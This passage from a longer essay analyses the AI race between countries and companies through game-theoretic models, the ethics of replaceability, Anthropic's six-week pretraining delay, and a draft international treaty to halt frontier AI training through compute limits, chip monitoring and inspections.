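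*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that people who favour racing usually have the D = 10 column in mind. The paper rejects that picture, partly because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. The 2026 post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out how likely doom must be before rivals leave this column. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the crossover probability is 1/(1 + k). That is 50% if the two are equal, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the crossover, because that matters only when the rival races.

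Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. If he also thinks doom is more than three times as bad as winning is good, he should prefer a world in which everyone stops to one in which only his side builds. He could still think an agreement to stop is impossible to enforce, but he couldn't say that his side would want to cheat on it without contradicting himself.

### When the size of the disaster cancels out

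The results in the D = 100 column depend on the assumption that a second racer makes disaster more likely. If the risk is instead 30% whether one country races or both do, a country facing a racing rival gets −4.2 − 0.3D by pausing and 1.4 − 0.3D by racing. Racing is better by 5.6, however large D is, because the country faces the same risk of disaster either way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models AGI development around this cancellation. Rivals choose when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster harms them all. Tan calls the conditions in which they deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". This region grows as D grows, because a worse disaster gives more deployments a negative expected value without giving anyone a reason to hold back. For the same reason, he expects smaller disasters to have little effect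 on the race, since they leave the winner's prize intact.

But even if D cancels out when a rival is racing, it doesn't when the rival has paused. In the modified example, a country that races alone gets 7 − 0.3D, which is negative if D is above about 23. Neither country would then want to break a joint pause. Tan assumes that the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who study the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model is the better guide if rivals can still stop together, and Tan's is better if each is certain that the other will continue.

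One of the two ways Tan suggests to close the suicide region is a penalty that falls only on the developer responsible for a disaster. This penalty doesn't cancel out, because the developer's rivals don't pay it. He thinks it could deter reckless deployment even though nobody could collect the money after an extinction, because a developer can't know beforehand how bad a failure would be. But it would be very hard to enforce against a powerful country.

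His other suggestion is to share the prize. In the worked example at D = 10, suppose the winner compensated the loser until each had 2. A country that raced alone would then get −0.4, compared with 0 for pausing together. Pausing would also be the better reply to a racing rival, so the countries would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's proposal for democracies to share AI's benefits with countries that support them has some of this effect, but a rival would have to believe that a country with a decisive advantage would keep its promise.

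### When one country is ahead

Real rivals are seldom exactly level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a pause on superintelligence would be in the interest of both a leading country and one behind it. Their model has four parameters:

- Capability gap (Δ): how far the leader is ahead.
- Winner's advantage (W): how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 for no difference to 1 for winner-takes-all.
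- Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C): how bad a disaster is for both countries, compared with a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ): how far the outcome depends on chance rather than on the gap.

A country that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races accepts a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. The researchers chose that figure after looking at surveys of experts.

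If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Write s for a racing country's level of safety, here 0.85, and B for (1 − s)/σ, which measures the boost from racing. The leader should reply to a pausing rival by pausing if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and should reply to a racing rival by pausing if

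C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For the country behind, P replaces 1 − P in both formulas. Comparing the results gives four regimes. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each wants to copy the other, as at D = 45 in the worked example. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it.

The values of C below follow from these formulas when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Racing gives a country the same boost as an extra 0.15 of capability.

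| Leader's gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.1, the country behind can overtake a pausing leader by racing, so only a greater fear of disaster will deter it. The leader can pause and still be more likely to win if the gap is 0.2.

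A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize W is 0.7 instead of 1, two countries that are level can sustain a joint pause once C reaches 0.8, rather than 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

These thresholds are low. Someone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should find that both countries want to pause in every row of the table. But a country that "pauses" in this model can still develop superintelligence, only more slowly and with no risk of disaster. In a real halt neither country would get the prize, so cheating would be more tempting. A country racing against a rival that had stopped completely would be certain to win, so it would prefer to stop too only if C exceeded about 5.7, rather than 1.6. Yudkowsky and Soares would also deny that full precautions can bring the risk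 to zero with present methods.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes governments founded afterwards. This is evidence that concern has spread, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above a particular threshold. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and one co-author, Aguirre, campaigns for this kind of restraint. His involvement is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

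Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, applies the four regimes to Amodei's September essay. He calls it "a Subversion document" because Amodei expects China to keep racing while the United States slows down, and wants chip controls to stop China catching up. Sinha objects that in the model Subversion ends when the trailing country fears disaster more, and that cutting its supply of chips doesn't increase that fear. This fits the formulas, in which a larger gap makes the trailing country more inclined to race. Chip controls could still reduce the danger. If the leader pauses and its rival races, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the rival's chance of winning from 38% to 18%, and the overall risk of disaster from about 6% to about 3%.

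Sinha also quotes Donald Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He points out that such statements amount to setting W at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. A government that holds this view will act on it even if it is wrong about the prize.

### Secrets, mistakes and leaders

In the worked example, each country knows how much the other fears a disaster, but real governments have to guess. Suppose both countries actually put D at 45, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other puts it at 10 and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 50% confident that its rival will pause, and each needs 63% confidence to pause itself. Both race and get −12.1, although each would have paused if it had been confident that the other would.

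So the kind of information rivals have matters. Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities, but two frightened countries would each benefit from knowing how frightened the other is. Public warnings from scientists on both sides might help, since a government is more likely to believe that its rival is worried if the rival's own experts say so.

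Adding countries makes trust harder. If a country has five rivals, and each is independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all five pause is only 59%. Most countries have far fewer chips and researchers than they would need to build AGI soon, so an agreement between the United States and China could be enough at first. It would have to expand as AGI became cheaper to build.

Governments can lose by underestimating D but gain by overestimating it. If D is 45 but both governments believe it is 10, they race and get −12.1 instead of 0. If D is 10 but both believe it is 100, they pause and get 0 instead of the −1.6 they would have got by judging correctly. Overestimating D does harm if only one government does it, because that government pauses alone and gets −6.8. It would also do more harm if the payoff from pausing included the deaths that Bostrom attributes to delay.

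Experts can also be wrong about the probability of disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would continue work on the atomic bomb only if the chance of destroying the Earth was no more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. One early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had overlooked the effect of one isotope in its fuel.

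Finally, a leader's interests can differ from the country's. If a president at D = 45 values winning at 15 rather than 10, perhaps because it would secure re-election or a place in history, racing alone is worth 3 instead of −1, and the president will race whatever the rival does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that individual leaders might gamble on superintelligence to avoid dying of old age. Voters are also more likely to notice that a rival has won than that their own government has raised the risk of disaster by a few percentage points.

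The worked example also lets each country choose only once, which makes it too gloomy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, instead treats the contest between the United States and China as a series of interactions. A country that can choose repeatedly could pause briefly, watch its rival, and resume if the rival carried on. Suppose that this trial pause lowers its payoff by 0.1 if the rival races, and that if one country races, the other soon does too. Even at D = 10, where racing is always better in the one-off game, the trial is worthwhile if there is more than about a 6% chance that the rival will pause too. This works only if neither country can get far ahead before the other notices.

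## Whether one developer's restraint changes the outcome

A company can also pause briefly and see whether its rivals follow. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is the closest anyone has come to trying this so far. Amodei says that a company run on Anthropic's principles can make AI less risky overall than if the company didn't exist. If one company's presence can change how the whole industry behaves, its restraint probably can too. A common objection is that a pause can't matter because rivals will build whatever Anthropic doesn't. But anyone who makes this objection and accepts that a company can affect how its rivals build AGI has to explain why it can't also affect when they build it.

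### Replaceability

Philosophers and careers advisers call the underlying idea replaceability. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's choice saved fewer than 100 lives. Likewise, a researcher who helps to build a dangerous AI may add little danger if an equally good researcher would otherwise have done the work. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, so replaceability matters even to people who don't judge actions purely by their results.

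Comparing a person with their replacement leaves out what the replacement would otherwise have done. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this the iteration effect, because each replacement leaves a gap that somebody else fills. Suppose a researcher turns down a job at Anthropic, which hires someone from Google instead, and Google then hires someone from a university. If everyone in the chain is equally good, the university ends up one researcher short. If Google can't find anyone as good, the refusal slows down Google rather than Anthropic.

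The careers charity 80,000 Hours helped popularise the argument but later warned against relying on it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it argued that people who suit a job unusually well are hard to replace, and that nobody should be confident a job has little impact without a much more detailed analysis.

A frontier developer is harder to replace than most employees. If it stopped, its rivals would gain some of its customers, staff and chips, but at some cost and after some delay. So even if someone else would eventually build AGI, one developer's restraint could still affect when it arrives and how safe it is.

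### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he has to take the excuse seriously, and he asks whether the choice really has no effect.

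Some outcomes have what he calls an absolute threshold. In an election, a candidate who is one vote ahead wins, and further votes add nothing. Other outcomes change by degrees too small for anyone to notice. Someone who runs a heater during an electricity shortage might lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second.

Glover argues that these tiny contributions still count. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes only one of the 100 beans on every plate. No bandit has done any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together cause a harm, each is responsible for a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. He makes an exception for small contributions that never add up to anything noticeable,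 such as using a heater when everyone else in the country is heeding a call to save power.

Work on AGI can affect both when it arrives and who builds it first. The arrival date can shift by small amounts. If 1,000 researchers together bring AGI forward by a year, each one's share is nearly nine hours, assuming that nobody would have replaced them. Someone who thinks safety research needs the time would consider that speedup a harm, while someone who agrees with Bostrom that delay leads to deaths would consider it a benefit. Who builds AGI first is more like the result of an election, since a company that would have come third can drop out without changing the winner.

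Even when someone else would certainly take the job, Glover considers the side effects of refusing or accepting it. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do more useful work elsewhere, makes weapons research slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and works slowly on purpose has to deceive colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. But Glover accepts that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, as they might for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

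Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so still fewer buy it. Where a spiral is possible, one person's choice can have much larger effects than it seems to. But nobody can say in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. If one AI company paused, a second and then a third might follow, or none might.

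A person might also refuse to take part, whatever the results. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that a brave person takes no part in a lie even if the lie comes to dominate the world. Joy's readiness to quit came from a similar sense of duty. Glover admires people who act this way but thinks others may suffer because of their refusal. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, when soldiers will otherwise shoot all 20. The case for a careful developer building AGI has the same form. The big difference is that the developer, unlike the traveller who can see the soldiers, has to predict what its rivals will do, and its own choice may affect what they do.

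Glover also considers whether his view would do harm if everybody believed it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, explains the worry that people would use bad arguments about making no difference to excuse terrible behaviour. Glover replies that a moral view can be correct even if it is better not to spread it widely. AI founders, by contrast, have spread the argument in their emails, essays and company statements, where the next founder can adopt it.

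### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, though Legg already considered advanced AI one of the century's greatest dangers. Google bought the company in 2014. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, which led to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021 out of a similar distrust of OpenAI. An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, satirizes this pattern by proposing a new, safer laboratory as if the idea were original.

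This looks like one of Glover's spirals, in which each entrant gave the next a reason to enter. It is good evidence that worrying about safety doesn't stop people from joining a race, and that distrust of the current leader can make them join. There is also fairly strong evidence that the entrants sped up AI at one stage. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but that release made Google hurry out a public product. Anthropic had been more cautious. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The delay didn't prevent the rush, because ChatGPT came out first.

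We can't say how many years OpenAI's absence would have delayed AGI, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Suppose large language models would have appeared two years later. Researchers would then have started with better and cheaper chips and might have made up one of those years, so AGI would come only one year later. But ChatGPT also brought in an enormous amount of money, and some of today's data centres might not exist without it. In that case, the delay could exceed two years.

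Anthropic's share is even harder to estimate. By 2021 OpenAI and Google were already building large models, so Anthropic's entry probably mattered less than OpenAI's had. It took experienced people from OpenAI, which may have slowed that company, but it also added a strong competitor. We also see only the people who founded companies. Others who shared their fears may have decided against it, and we have no record of what they prevented.

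### How much time one company can buy

A pause by one company delays AGI only until the next developer catches up. The delay therefore lasts at most as long as the pause or the company's lead over the next developer that carries on, whichever is shorter. If the company isn't in the lead, its pause doesn't directly delay AGI.

Besides the 6 to 12 months between US and Chinese developers, Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the passage on LessWrong, where readers debated it. If "a few months" means three, a year-long pause has these effects:

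| Who pauses for a year | Who carries on | Longest delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A US company that isn't in the lead | The leader | None |
| The leading US company | US rivals 3 months behind | 3 months |
| All the leading US companies | Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind | 6 to 12 months |

If three US companies are equally likely to be ahead, a year-long pause by one of them delays AGI by about a month on average. A six-week pause by the leader could delay AGI by the full six weeks, because the leader would still be ahead when it resumed.

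These gaps are one chief executive's estimates, and short gaps make his company's six weeks look more generous. Public releases can also mislead about who is ahead, because companies keep strong models to themselves. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic was further ahead early in the year than the products on sale suggested.

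Open-weight models, which anyone can download, set another limit. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, so 6 to 12 months is a rough estimate of their lag too. If US companies paused for much longer than a year, open-weight models, which nobody can recall, might reach the level at which those companies had stopped. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that such models handled 56% of the text passing through the software company Vercel's popular gateway in August 2026, up from 13% in April. These figures measure use rather than lag. The models earned only 14% of the spending, which suggests that customers like them for cheap, routine work and still pay for closed models when they want the best.

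The simple rule also leaves out how a pause affects the followers' speed. Chinese laboratories would slow down because they would have fewer American outputs to copy, but rivals that took on the paused company's engineers and chips would speed up.

### If Anthropic stopped alone

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good to have a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company thought the other leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

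Some people on LessWrong argued that if Anthropic believed its own warnings, it should stop first. They imagined it halting capabilities work for about three months, putting all its resources into safety, letting outsiders check that it had done so, and inviting its rivals to do the same. They didn't expect many rivals to catch up in that time, and they hoped the shock would push governments to act.

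Their best evidence was that the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute after Anthropic held back its Mythos model. But Mythos was alarmingly good at hacking, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was due to Anthropic's restraint. Opponents thought that politicians would dismiss a pause over a vaguer danger as arrogance or hype. They also thought Anthropic could use the tactic only once, because if it resumed after three months with little to show, people would take its next warning less seriously. They preferred to wait until more researchers at other companies were worried. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown a specific danger that anyone can understand, which weakens the case for waiting.

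Opponents also feared that Anthropic would lose its influence, since governments listen to companies with leading models. A short pause might not reduce that influence much, because Anthropic would still have its current models to sell. The greater risk is that rivals would release better models during the pause, and customers switch quickly. TechCentral.ie reports that two days after GPT-6 Astra reached Vercel's gateway, it accounted for a third of the spending there on OpenAI's models. Most of that money probably came from existing OpenAI customers, but a company that released nothing new for a year would risk losing its own customers to rivals.

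The length of a pause also affects whether Anthropic would lose staff and computing power to competitors. Anthropic has already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety during the present delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so a brief pause needn't drive people away. In a long one, those who wanted to build more capable models would probably leave for companies still building them. Anthropic could use its chips for safety research for a few months, but if it gave up rented chips, the owners could rent them to its competitors.

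Supporters of a pause also argued that Anthropic's lead matters less than the company thinks. If alignment is easy, any leading developer will manage it, since even a reckless one wants to keep control of its AI. If alignment is nearly impossible, Anthropic will fail too. The argument is right in both cases, but it omits the one Amodei is betting on, in which an unusually careful developer would succeed where others would fail.

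Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if anyone else does, which makes stopping alone a bad bet. As in the earlier break-even arithmetic, the comparison also depends on Anthropic's chance of being first. If that is one in three, the overall risk of things going wrong is about 33% if Anthropic carries on and 40% if it quits for good. Quitting would then be worthwhile only if it had more than a one in three chance of bringing about a joint slowdown that cut everyone's risk to 20%. A three-month pause would risk much less. If it reduced Anthropic's chance of being first to one in four, the overall risk would rise to 35%, and the pause would be worthwhile if its chance of bringing about the same slowdown were more than one in nine. So an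 argument against leaving the race isn't necessarily an argument against a short pause.

Even one in nine may be optimistic, because rivals have little reason to respond to a pause that they can't check and that might end at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than companies deciding separately to slow down.

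### Google and the six-week delay

Google was gaining on Anthropic around the time Amodei announced the delay. Freedom Bunker, a partisan news site, counts four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest being Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google says Neon ranks first on an independent index of coding agents, and Mowshowitz describes the feedback on the model as "remarkably positive" in *AI #196*.

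Customers seem to have noticed. On one Sunday soon after Neon's launch, developers using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of what they spent on the two companies' models. These figures come from *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026), a short item on the financial news site Zonebourse.

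The dates suggest that Anthropic's restraint didn't cause this shift. Neon came out 12 days before Amodei announced the delay. Investors could have learned of it earlier from Anthropic's stock market filing on 26 October, but Google can't train and release a new family of models in three weeks. The delay also affects a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain, so nobody could have bought it in November even without the delay. A simpler explanation for the shift is that Neon costs 25% less than Claude Opus 5.5.

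The shift may be small. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), which analysed a year of OpenRouter's public data, warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market, because many companies buy directly from developers or through large cloud providers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, still puts Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on access to models through their own software at 55%, and Google's at 9%. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic took at least 61% of spending every month from December 2025 to August 2026. The Vercel data ends before any Gemini 4 model came out, so it can't show whether Google has since caught up.

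Investors were not obviously alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which required some funds to buy them. Tech Trenches, which reports both facts, says it can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence rather than delaying its own next model. Dearnaley thinks safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as long during the autumn. If he is right, Anthropic's delay hardly changed its position relative to OpenAI, while Google gained on both.

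A few weeks is too short a time to show whether restraint spreads. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so a rival that decided on 30 November to slow down or speed up might not release a model that reflected the decision until well into 2027. Even then, outsiders would need to know what the rival had planned before. Embedded evaluators could see those plans, so the next company's pause would be a much better test than this one.

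## Whether a worldwide halt could be agreed and checked

If Amodei's estimate of the gaps between developers is right, a pause by every leading US company would delay AGI by a year at most. A longer delay would require China to join, and eventually every country able to build a large data centre. The most detailed plan for such a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles and lists precedents for each, mostly from arms control. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would stop development before AGI because of the risk of recursive self-improvement.

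### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would handle the details. The main limits count the arithmetic operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
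| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are very low. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, and 10^24 is about a twentieth of the computation he estimates was used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do, and because better methods will get more out of the same computation by the time any treaty takes effect.

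Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, since anyone can download many of them and no treaty could recall the copies. The halt would therefore freeze AI at roughly the level it had reached when countries signed.

That part of the plan now looks outdated. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training because it wasn't obvious that using existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if models became able to do much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control their use, which would require more invasive inspections. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to a company figure reported in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). A treaty signed now would probably need controls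 on use, even though writing code under human direction is much less than running a research programme.

### Counting chips

Inspectors can count computing hardware because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, transmission lines and waste heat.

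Under the draft, anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site. The number comes from working out how long a hidden cluster would take to break the training limit. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters get there much sooner:

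| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters could break the limit fastest and are also the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues expect little trouble finding clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Investigators would use sales records, electricity data, interviews with data centre technicians, undercover purchases and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough power to disguise a data centre. The draft is inconsistent about the deadline. One article gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster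 above the size limit, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret stock of 10,000 could exceed the training limit in little more than a day, but a model at that limit would be far smaller than today's best. The same chips would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27, and someone would have to power, cool and staff the site all that time without anyone revealing it. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small clusters without the halt failing, as long as training methods didn't improve much.

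Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. Training a model moves much more data between chips than using one does, so inspectors could require connections too slow for large-scale training to be practical. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results match. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. Monitoring devices built into the chips might one day replace most of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that versions able to resist a determined government were two to five years away.

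Under the clause on surprise inspections, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the United States and China both agreed to each inspection. This weakens the clause, because either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the clause is based, handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to keep watching each other anyway, and a veto would look very suspicious. But a suspicious government might leave the treaty, when an inspection could have reassured it.

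### Watching research

Better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week.

The draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. It would restrict work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would penalise violations, interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and say only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development.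 They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think the halt would fail without it.

Interviews and job records might well expose a secret programme that employed hundreds of people, but probably not five people with a new idea and ordinary computers, as the draft's commentary admits. Methods also improve unevenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, a gain equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Another such discovery could make the treaty's limits obsolete before inspectors knew about it.

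Fudan University's analysis is more pessimistic. It argues that inspectors can find missile silos, but outsiders can hardly detect algorithms or AI training in private data centres. It adds that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, so no pause could cover them all. The analysis is right about algorithms, but its point about data centres applies much better to small clusters than to the enormous ones that frontier developers use. Most start-ups and universities also couldn't afford a frontier training run.

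### A ban compared with a speed limit

Amodei has suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that satellites could count missiles, but "a rate of self-improvement cannot be counted from anywhere". A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

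Inspectors inside the building could tell those two activities apart. That would be most of their job under a halt, because any large training run would be a violation. Under a speed limit, the training would be legal, and inspectors would have to judge whether the new model was improving faster than the rules allowed. A halt is therefore easier to check than a speed limit, although governments will find it much harder to accept. Amodei's proposed waiting period is also easier to check than a speed limit because it depends on a date, but China would still have to let inspectors see which models its companies use for research.

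Governments could set a measurable speed limit on AI development by limiting hardware. The computation used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, while better methods have added the equivalent of another threefold increase. Together these amount to roughly 13-fold growth a year, or almost four doublings. If governments froze the computation used for training and methods kept improving at the same rate, about 1.6 doublings a year would remain. The figure might be lower, because research on methods also needs chips for experiments. A hardware limit could therefore slow progress by more than half, but not stop it.

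### Enforcing and ending the halt

Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These measures would also apply to countries that never joined. Members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. As precedents, Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

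Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but nobody could bomb an American or Chinese data centre without risking a nuclear war, so the threat of force would mainly restrain weaker countries. The two countries most able to build AGI would keep to the agreement only while both wanted it. The agreement would require a country that left to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, but North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

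The halt has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues don't say in the draft how anyone would judge whether these conditions had been met. The United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the rules, so either could keep the ban in force indefinitely. This is one of the ways Bostrom fears a pause could go wrong.

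Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The economic harm could be large. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could account for 2.5% of the US economy next year. Governments would also gain powers to track researchers and centralise computing, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues consider this less dangerous than the present course, which they think could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

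They also worry that a country could break the agreement quickly, because its chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would deprive everyone of the AI they already use. The agreement also depends on dangerous models continuing to need a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but would become less reliable the longer they waited.

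### Earlier cases of restraint

Martin says the AI industry has a "collective fatalism", the belief that if people can invent something, someone eventually will. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's survey of AI researchers, has collected counterexamples, which it calls resisted technological temptations. These are technologies people had good reason to want but held back from, such as geoengineering and, in many countries, nuclear power. In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Grace also mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

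These cases show that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for decades, but not that the restraint was wise. Many people may have died because of the vaccine ban. Restraint was also easier in these cases than it would be with AGI, because no country expected a strep vaccine to let a rival dominate it. The cases below each resemble AGI more closely in some respect.

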